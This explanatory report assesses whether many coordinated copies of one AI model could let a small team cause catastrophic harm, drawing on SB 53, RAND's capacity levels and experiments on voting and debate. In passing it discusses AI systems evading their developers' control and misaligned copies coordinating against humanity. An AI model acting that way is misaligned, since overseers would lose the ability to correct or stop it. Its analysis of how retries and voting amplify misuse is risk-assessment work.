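# Many copies of one AI model in the hands of a small team: could they cause large-scale harm?

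## What a multi-copy harness is, and what would count as large-scale harm

A multi-copy harness is software that runs many copies of one AI model at once so that they can divide work, check each other's results and debate answers. Could such software let one person or a handful of people cause harm on a scale that used to take a large organisation? Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a hacker whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies in autumn 2026, while the hacker did almost none of the work. Those breaches were far from a catastrophe, so the answer depends on what counts as large-scale harm and on what a team of a given size could do before such software existed.

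### Models, copies and agents

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a program that reads text and writes replies. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, estimates that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By RAND's rule of thumb, three words make about four tokens. Developers measure and bill use by the token.

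A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. All copies of a model share the same weights, but each has its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier output in its session. One copy therefore has no access to another's work unless other software passes messages between them. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, or shared errors, because their weights are identical.

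An agent is a copy that works toward a goal in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The agent reads its history, chooses an action such as a web search or a piece of code to run, receives the result, adds the action and result to the history, and starts again. If the history outgrows the context window, the software removes part of it, and the agent loses that information.

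The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. A model alone only produces text; the harness carries out the search, runs the code and stores the history. A multi-copy harness also starts and coordinates the copies. Kim and colleagues write such a system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they act in. C records which agents can message which others, and Ω is the policy that combines many outputs into one result and decides when to stop. C and Ω belong to the harness, and a user can change both without changing the model's weights. A better harness can therefore raise what an existing model achieves without new training or a new release.

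Who can build a multi-copy harness depends partly on who has access to the model. Many developers keep their weights private and can monitor how customers use their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. RAND's report on the theft of private weights concludes that a thief would need little more than computing power to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

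### Four ways to arrange the copies

The simplest arrangement is a set of independent copies. Each works alone, on the same task or on its own part of a larger one, and the harness collects the outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the harness only joins the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, so any benefit comes from parallel work alone. Other harnesses add a vote or a checker, which is a test, program or person that can tell a correct result from a wrong one.

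In another arrangement, one agent acts as an orchestrator. It splits the task, hands the parts to subagents, reads what they return, and either issues new instructions or assembles the result. The orchestrator can catch a subagent's error before it spreads. It is also a bottleneck, because everything the subagents learn has to pass through its context, usually in shortened form.

Peer agents that share a forum have no such centre. Each agent posts its findings where the others can read them, or writes to the others directly, and decides what to do next based on what it reads. A swarm is any group of agents that share information and coordinate, whether or not one of them leads.

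Copies can also debate. Each copy answers the same question, reads the other answers, criticises them and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, the copies reach a consensus, or a vote or a judge picks the winner. Kim and colleagues classify debate as "decentralized", meaning that every agent is linked to every other. A forum has the same links, but its agents usually do different pieces of work and share discoveries, which widens what the group covers. Debate instead adds scrutiny to a single piece of work. Kim and colleagues also test a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs subagents that can write to each other.

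The arrangements differ greatly in how many times they call the model. Let k be the number of steps each agent may take, n the number of agents, d the number of debate rounds, and r the number of orchestration rounds. Kim and colleagues' formulas give about k calls for a single agent, nk for independent copies, dnk for debating copies, and rnk for an orchestrated team, plus a few calls to combine results. With ten steps, five agents and three rounds, a single agent makes 10 calls, independent copies make about 50, and debating copies or an orchestrated team make about 150.

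### Harness gain and actor uplift

This difference in computing use complicates any claim that a team of copies beats one copy. If the team made fifteen times as many calls, a single agent with the same amount of computing might have done as well. Researchers therefore compare the two on a matched budget, which means that one agent and many agents may use the same total number of tokens. Kim and colleagues approximate this by matching the total number of steps, so each member of a team gets fewer steps than the single agent. They criticize earlier comparisons for letting prompts, tools and budgets vary along with the arrangement of agents, so that nobody could tell which of these had made the difference.

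Harness gain is how much better a model does with a multi-copy harness than as a single agent. Comparing the two on the same budget shows whether coordination itself helps. For misuse, the gain on unequal budgets matters too, since a criminal has no reason to hold spending constant. If fifteen times the computing is cheap and gets the job done, it makes little practical difference whether the coordination or the extra computing produced the result.

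Actor uplift is a different quantity: how much more a person or group achieves with the AI system than with the tools they had before. Harness gain compares two set-ups of a machine, while actor uplift compares two situations of a person. Write P₀ for what a person achieves with earlier tools, P₁ for what the same person achieves with a single agent, and Pₙ for the result with a harness of n copies. Then

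actor uplift = Pₙ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (Pₙ − P₁).

Only the last bracket concerns the harness. It may not equal the harness gain in a benchmark, because there the researchers choose the task, set up the tools and supply the checker.

Harness gain and uplift can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a single agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and a harness completes 60, a harness gain of 20 tasks. An expert who could already complete the same 60 by other means gets no uplift, except perhaps in speed. A novice who cannot tell the harness's right results from its wrong ones may get little from the extra 20. Another novice, who could complete only 5 tasks before and completes 40 with a single agent, gets a large uplift without any multi-copy harness. So a high score for a team of agents is weak evidence about what an untrained person can do with it, and we can't infer much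 from a novice's success about whether the number of copies mattered.

### A threshold for large-scale harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) provides a usable threshold for large-scale harm. The state enacted it in September 2025 to make developers of the most advanced models publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have since enacted.

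The act's threshold covers three kinds of conduct by the model. The first is giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

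Because of the proviso about oversight, a small team that closely steered its agents through a cyberattack could do several billion dollars of damage and still fall outside the clause on cyberattacks. The act also covers only "frontier models", those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, although according to its preamble, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Neither distinction changes the harm to victims, so a better test is whether one incident causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, whichever model the attackers used and however closely they supervised it.

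Two of the act's exclusions are also worth keeping. The act does not count information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion reflects the idea of actor uplift, which is the difference a model makes compared with what people had before. The act also does not count harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A harness is other software, so applying this exclusion means separating what the model added from what the program around it would have done anyway.

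The words "single incident" affect how the threshold applies to many copies. Twenty thousand thefts of $100,000 each total $2 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold, and the act does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. Such a campaign would still be large-scale harm in the ordinary sense. Its goal is parallel, meaning that it consists of many separate parts and each counts by itself, so the thief profits from every theft that succeeds. A chained goal requires a long series of dependent steps, all of which must succeed. Evidence that agents are good at campaigns of theft is not evidence that they can bring about one event that kills hundreds of people.

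### A scale for the size of the team

RAND's report sorts offensive cyber operations by resources and skill into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which RAND developed in consultation with experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and builds on them. Each level describes operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a stated team, so the figures below are upper limits.

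| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the team starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | several days | $1,000 | no infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | $10,000 | personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure; insiders have less of everything except access |
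| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | $1 billion | infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND describes the OC levels as points on a continuum, with each level including the capacities of those below it. The levels classify operations rather than organisations. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a skilled criminal group that attacks targets at random may be working at OC1 or OC2.

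The labour required rises steeply between levels. If "several months" means six, an OC3 operation takes about five person-years of work and an OC4 operation takes 100. Copies of a model might supply this labour, because work that consists of reading and writing text has become cheap. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget pays for at least 200 million tokens, or some 150 million words. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives researchers' estimate of the cost of the autumn 2026 operation as about $5,000, which is within the OC2 budget.

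Labour is only part of what separates the levels. An OC4 operation also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and staff who recruit human sources or enter buildings, and a team can't get any of these by starting more copies. The budgets also understate the gap. RAND points out that one more attack costs a state much less than it would from scratch, because the state has already paid for tools it can reuse. A newcomer with $10 million and a good harness would therefore start well behind an OC4 institution that spends the same amount.

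The scale was designed for cyber operations and fits other attacks less well. For a biological attack, the numbers of people, months and dollars still give a rough idea of size, but the last column would have to list laboratories, materials and hands-on laboratory skill.

The question now has two parts. Can a team at OC1, OC2 or OC3 with a multi-copy harness carry out an operation that used to need OC4 or OC5, and could the result pass the SB 53 threshold? These need separate answers because RAND's levels measure what goes into an operation, while the threshold measures the damage it causes. A lone amateur who performs like a ten-person syndicate has moved up two levels but may still cause nothing worse than a string of costly thefts. A syndicate that picks a sufficiently fragile target might cause more than $1 billion in damage without moving up at all.

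### Misuse and misalignment

Harm from many copies can begin with misuse or misalignment. In misuse, people have a harmful goal and the AI system helps them pursue it. In misalignment, the AI system pursues a harmful goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. The preamble to SB 53 draws a similar line, referring to risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and listing hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Of the act's three kinds of conduct, help with a weapon is usually misuse and evasion of control is usually misalignment. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person ordered it.

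The distinction between misuse and a swarm that nobody directs affects which measurements matter. For misuse, the size and skill of the human team and actor uplift are central. An undirected swarm has no human team to place on RAND's scale, so what matters is what the agents can do together and whether anyone can stop them. The two risks also interact. A criminal who launches a thousand copies needs them to stay on task, so agents that drift from their instructions are less useful to the criminal, but they may be no less dangerous to other people.

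## Theory: what more copies can and cannot add

Once a developer has trained a model, the number of copies that can run depends only on the available computing power. Some writers on AI risk have argued that having many copies could be enough to make AI dangerous, even if no copy is more capable than a skilled person. How far this is true depends on what each copy can do and how the work is divided among them.

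### The argument from numbers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out an early version of the argument in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ngo expected that whoever trained one would copy it many times to get more work done, and would connect the copies to share new knowledge. The group might then count as one "collective AGI", more capable than any member. Ngo compared this to human history as chimpanzees might see it, in which millions of humans took over the world by building on each other's knowledge, though none was clever enough to do it alone. Ngo did not give a number of copies, and acknowledged that numbers are an imperfect substitute for ability, since he thought doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than bringing in a second person.

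In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a model could run at once. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the machines that trained it can afterwards run many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared that many copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His concern was that misaligned AI systems in such numbers could coordinate against humanity and win without being smarter than people.

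Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used the same method in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) and arrived at a smaller workforce. The post forecasts that the developer of "GPT2030", a hypothetical language model of 2030, would have enough computing for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million years, or for about 1.5 million copies at once. By the same method, the computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was worth only 3,400 years. Steinhardt assumed a training run one hundredth the size of Karnofsky's, but this explains only part of the gap, because Karnofsky's assumption would have raised Steinhardt's estimate only to something closer to 18 million years.

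Ngo, Karnofsky and Steinhardt all assume that each copy is very capable. Ngo's copies are generally intelligent, so any of them can take on any role in the group. Karnofsky's can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Steinhardt's are superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics but worse than people at other tasks, and they can work for several human-equivalent days before someone has to reset or steer them. In late 2026 the leading models fit Steinhardt's description better than the other two. They prove research-level theorems and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they can't yet replace a remote worker across a whole job, so a million copies could not do everything a million employees could.

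These estimates concern the organisation that owns the training machines. A small team rents its copies or runs an open-weight model on hired hardware, so its budget limits how many it can run. Steinhardt puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $10,000 pays for 2 billion tokens, or about 7.6 years of text at the speed of human thought, around the clock. The $1 million budget of an OC3 syndicate pays for about 760 years, compared with the 100 person-years of work in an OC4 operation. These figures overstate the labour, since agents use many tokens to reread their own history, and Steinhardt notes that a word from a model often accomplishes less than a word from a person. Even a modest budget still buys plenty of text, but whether that text produces results depends on the structure of the task.

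### Many tries at one task

Suppose that one copy succeeds at a task with probability p. If k copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. So if someone pays for a hundred attempts, a model that fails 49 times in 50 can still usually produce a success.

However, the 87% is only the chance that at least one of the hundred results is correct. Someone still has to find a correct one, and the wrong results may look just as convincing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the test questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

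*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for how much an imperfect checker helps. If a checker accepts a share β of correct results and a share α of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is correct by β/α. Suppose a checker for the 2% task above accepts 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 results, about 2 are correct and 98 are wrong, so on average the checker accepts 1.9 correct results and 4.9 wrong ones, and only 28% of accepted results are correct. A second check of the same quality would raise this to 88% and a third to over 99%, if the checks make their mistakes independently. A checker that accepts correct and wrong results at the same rate doesn't help, however many copies produce results for it to check.

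Harmful goals differ in how easily a user can check whether the model's help has worked. A thief can see whether the money has arrived. A novice who asks for help in an unfamiliar technical field may have no way to test the answer except by acting on it, and further copies asked to review the answer may repeat the original mistake.

The formula for repeated tries also requires the tries to be independent. A success rate of 2% could mean that every try at every task has a 2% chance of success, or that the model always solves 2 tasks in 100 and never the other 98, in which case a hundred tries are no better than one. Most models probably fall in between, and we can't tell where from the average success rate alone.

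### Chains, votes and shared errors

If a chained goal has s steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pˢ. For 50 steps at 98% each, this is about 36%.

Real chains can do better or worse than this. Without the assumption of independence, Aksu's bounds for the same 50 steps run from 0% to 98%. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), on agents that work out value-added tax, gives reasons for both. The success rate is higher than the formula predicts if errors cluster on the same hard cases, because more of the other cases are then completed without error. It is lower if errors are spread over many cases, or if handing work from one agent to another introduces new ones.

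Extra copies can make a chain of steps more reliable by voting at each step. When three copies answer independently and the majority decides, the step is correct with probability p²(3 − 2p). If p is 98%, the vote is correct 99.88% of the time, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 36% to 94%. A better model could do about as well without voting, since a single copy that is right 99.9% of the time at each step completes the chain 95% of the time.

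Voting amplifies the copies' existing tendency. On a question with two possible answers, adding voters helps if each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With many possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. A vote could succeed on the 2% task above only if the wrong answers were scattered very widely.

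The calculation for three voters also assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies with identical weights. Suppose instead that the copies share half of their errors. On 1% of steps, all three are wrong together and voting cannot help. On the remaining steps, each copy errs independently about 1% of the time, and voting removes nearly all of these errors. The chance of completing the chain falls to about 60%.

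| Method at each of the 50 steps | Chance that the step is right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 98% | 36.4% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.88% | 94.2% |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared | 98.97% | 59.6% |
| Majority of an unlimited number, half of errors shared | 99% | 60.5% |
| Up to two tries and a perfect checker, independent errors | 99.96% | 98.0% |

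In the fourth row, going from three voters to an unlimited number gains less than one percentage point, because only the shared errors are left. Shared errors would also lower the last row to about 60%, but the checker would still show which step had failed, so a person or a different model could take over.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model: when errors tend to occur together, some error remains however large the committee. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If N copies vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth

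N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Real correlations can be far higher: *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.906 on estimation problems, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1, and in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) three trading signals from one model were worth 1.03.

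The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made a similar point about goals. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a future in which a few companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs. He counted all these copies as "basically 10 minds", because the copies of each AI would have the same values.

### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that voting can make long chains of steps reliable comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, single models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which is at most 63 moves.

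Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The copy received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were wrong more often. The system made every move correctly.

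If each answer is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong alternative, this procedure selects the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A single copy that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If copies vote on each move and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance rises to about 34%. With a lead of four, it rises to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few more votes per step than short ones. Meyerson and colleagues concluded that such systems may be able to solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies".

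The puzzle was unusually well suited to the method, though. Each copy had the strategy in its instructions, so the experiment tested only execution and not the work of finding a plan, which Meyerson and colleagues call insight. A few lines of text described the whole situation, so no copy needed to remember anything else. Each step had one correct answer, so the harness could count votes by looking for exact matches. The puzzle didn't change while the copies voted, and a wrong vote wasted only a few tokens. In a computer network, by contrast, defenders react to an intruder, and a failed attempt may expose the whole operation.

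Above all, the errors were rare and nearly independent. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times, and the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. But one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, they supplied the strategy, gave each move to a separate copy and tried voting. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, this failed beyond n = 11, although n = 12 requires only 168 moves. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. On those steps the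 copies kept agreeing on the same wrong move, so more votes didn't help. The same kind of harness had completed a million steps of the Hanoi puzzle, which suggests that the number of steps matters less than whether the model consistently gets any one of them wrong.

A more complex harness recovered some of the loss. When the copies disagreed about a move, Pushkin and Abbé's system had them work out the next eight moves from both the current and the previous position, then vote. This got o4-mini to n = 13. The hard steps also differed greatly between models, which suggests that mixing models would help more than adding copies of one. Some shared errors can therefore be corrected. But the lookahead starts only when the copies disagree, so it cannot catch an error they all make. *Model Capability Dominates* also tested a simpler remedy, giving each copy a different problem-solving strategy,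 and found that it did not work in competition mathematics.

### Speed, supervision and communication

More copies can also finish the same work sooner. The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the limit on this in 1967. If a fraction f of the work must be done in sequence and n agents divide the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

If f is 20%, ten agents work 3.6 times as fast as one, and a hundred agents work 4.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the work more than five times as fast, because the sequential fifth takes as long as before. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the law set a realistic upper bound for teams of up to five agents on programming tasks.

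Someone who controls the hardware can also shorten the sequential part of the work by running fewer copies faster. According to Steinhardt, a developer can in principle give up k³ parallel copies to run one copy k² times as fast, so 125 copies would become a single copy working at 25 times the speed. A team that rents its copies from a developer can't rearrange the machines like this, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a wait for something in the physical world.

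In a small team, much of the sequential work may fall to people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to human judgement. It treats the agents as processors and the novel parts of a task, which a person has to think through, as the sequential fraction. If a person has to decide 5% of the work, the task can be done at most 20 times faster, however many copies the team runs. The team could let the agents decide instead, but then it accepts their errors on the novel parts.

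Communication also takes time. If n agents all talk to each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. If they all report to one coordinator, the number of channels grows only in proportion to n. *Avalon-M1* (2026) converts this into working time by assuming that each channel takes up a fraction c of the time of each agent it connects. Each agent in a fully connected group then has 1 − c(n − 1) of its time left for the task, while agents in a reporting tree have an average of 1 − 2c(n − 1)/n left.

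With c = 1%, 50 fully connected agents spend about half their time talking and do the work of 25 agents who never talk. That is the most such a group can achieve, because each further agent takes up more of the others' time than it contributes. At 100 agents, the group does only as much work as a single agent. In a tree of 100 agents, the average agent keeps 98% of its time. But a coordinator with 99 direct subordinates would have only 1% left, so a large tree needs several layers. Reports usually lose detail at each layer as they are shortened. Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful when they need little communication with each other.

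### Parallel and chained goals

A parallel goal, such as theft from many victims, largely avoids these limits. If N copies each attempt a different target and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np, so a thousand attempts at 2% yield about 20. Shared errors make the total less predictable but don't change its expected value, because each success counts whether or not the other copies succeed. The copies need little communication, and a successful theft is easy to recognise. Amdahl's law also matters less, because it limits how much sooner a fixed job can be finished. *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that more agents can instead take on more routine problems in the same time, which is known as Gustafson's law. The proceeds should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies until the team runs out of vulnerable targets or defenders respond.

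A goal that depends on a series of steps is at most as likely to succeed as the least reliable step. If a model is right 98% of the time on each of 49 steps and always wrong on the fiftieth, the chance of success is zero, whether there is one copy or a million. More copies help with steps where errors are random or where an easy test shows which of many attempts has worked. They don't help where every copy makes the same mistake, and they help little where each attempt uses up scarce materials or risks discovery.

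Steinhardt's conditions for work that suits a large digital workforce fit this division. The work should draw on the model's strengths, need only data that is quick to collect, and either break into parts the model performs reliably or give automatic feedback. Steinhardt judged that mathematics and cyberattacks on many targets meet these conditions, and contrasted them with work that depends on costly physical experiments.

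For small teams, the theory predicts that a multi-copy harness will add most to campaigns against many separate victims and to searches in which a machine can test each result. It should add less to a long plan for a single event that kills hundreds of people. The team's expertise should matter more there, because a person has to supply the steps that every copy gets wrong and recognise false results. But the two kinds of goal can overlap. A wide search takes little effort per target, so an attacker can tolerate many failures, and one success against an unusually fragile system could do more damage than all the other successes combined.

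## Experiments on copies that argue and vote

A small team that can't judge an answer itself might hope that the copies can reach a sound one by criticising one another. Researchers have tested this kind of debate since 2023, mostly on exam-style questions with known answers. How useful it looks depends heavily on what they compare it with.

### A round of debate

Most later work builds on the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each copy first answers alone. In each later round, the harness gives every copy the others' answers and reasoning, and each copy revises its answer. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most common answer is used.

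In one example, two copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other answered 595, which is correct. After they read each other's working, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and the second kept 595. In the next round, the first copy accepted 595.

Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69%, and a debate 82%. On school maths problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases the debate reached the right answer even though every copy started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. However, debate's lead over voting in school maths was within the margin of error, and debate required at least twice as many calls to the model.

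### Debate against plain voting

In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' debate method and several others, including plain voting, with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, including medical exams, graduate-level science, trick arithmetic and chess. With each method at its best settings, debate beat voting on two sets, tied on two and lost on three. On the science questions, a single agent beat both.

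Smit and colleagues also tried a system in which a second agent challenges the first in front of a judge, and its performance depended heavily on the settings. On medical licensing questions, it went from the worst method to the best once they told the second agent to agree 90% of the time. On the trick arithmetic, strong disagreement worked better. They could tell which setting suited which questions because they had the answers, which a team working on an open question would not have.

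*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) isolated the effect of debate by running five copies on seven benchmarks and comparing a vote on their first answers with a vote after they had debated. The table gives the paper's averages for two small open-weight models, along with Du and colleagues' results and the two widest gaps between debate and voting that Smit and colleagues found.

| Test | One copy | Vote | Debate |
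|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, arithmetic | 67% | 69% | 82% |
| Du and colleagues, school maths | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| Smit and colleagues, medical licensing questions | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Smit and colleagues, clinical knowledge questions | 76% | 78% | 73% |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds | 62% | 72% | 69% |

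Further rounds of debate lowered both models' average scores. The results differ most from those of 2023 in arithmetic, where the Qwen copies scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a copy treats its peers' answers as extra evidence. Suppose that a copy starts with evidence worth A answers, a share p of which favours the correct one. It then reads n answers from peers who are each right with probability p. The expected share in favour of the correct answer becomes

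(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A particular debate may make the copies more or less accurate, but the model of debate predicts no change on average. It leaves out the quality of the arguments, so its prediction would be wrong if good arguments persuaded copies much more often than bad ones. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly the same from round to round, as predicted.

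In other comparisons, too, the effect of debate was near zero or slightly negative. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that three debating copies beat a vote on their first answers by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The group had beaten a single plain answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer did better when compared with several independent answers from the same model. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may be lower across the field.

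Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B and counted the tokens. Three rounds took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers, because the copies read each other's messages. The debate scored 56.7% on difficult exam questions. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

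These tests mostly used small or old models, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Better designs may also exist. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had mostly settled on one design by convention, without comparing it systematically with others.

### Larger groups

Adding more copies to a debate can make its answers less accurate. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose with the first few agents and then fell, while with models a tenth of that size it fell with every agent added.

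Longer discussions also mean longer contexts, which can make a model less accurate. To rule out this explanation, the researchers padded the discussions with neutral text so that every group size had the same amount to read. Accuracy still rose and then fell as groups grew. In abstract algebra, two Qwen agents were right 61% of the time, four agents 73%, and eight agents 65%. The pattern also appeared in a debate arrangement, where accuracy in algebra peaked at 75% with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six.

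The exact peaks deserve little weight because each subject had only 17 questions, which the groups answered three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The larger losses are harder to attribute to chance, such as the 27-point fall in Llama's accuracy on logical reasoning between one agent and eight. Li, Gu and colleagues think this happens because discussion breaks up a line of reasoning that one agent would have kept together. Their groups did not vote, so the result doesn't conflict with the million-step Hanoi experiment, in which the copies voted on each move without talking to each other.

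### Why copies are poor critics of each other

Criticism helps when the critic notices something the author missed, which is less likely among copies of one model because they share errors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike their choices are. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, but much less than people would in the same situation.

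Copies also tend to agree with each other's arguments. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), recent models debated 50 questions of political and social opinion. Even when told to challenge every position, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed in only 8–12% of their replies, compared with 39–44% in groups that mixed models from three developers. In every kind of group, more than 90% of final choices matched the initial ones. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the copies should have changed their minds.

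When copies discuss questions that have correct answers, their errors become more alike. Batra and colleagues compared debating copies with copies that reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After twelve rounds, three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that worked alone. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five debating copies all agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

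A debate transcript isn't a reliable record of why a copy changed its answer. Batra and colleagues took copies that were about to switch and made them answer after reading the other answers but before writing any reasoning. In about half to two-thirds of cases, depending on the model, the copies already chose the answer they would later argue for.

### When one copy knows something the others don't

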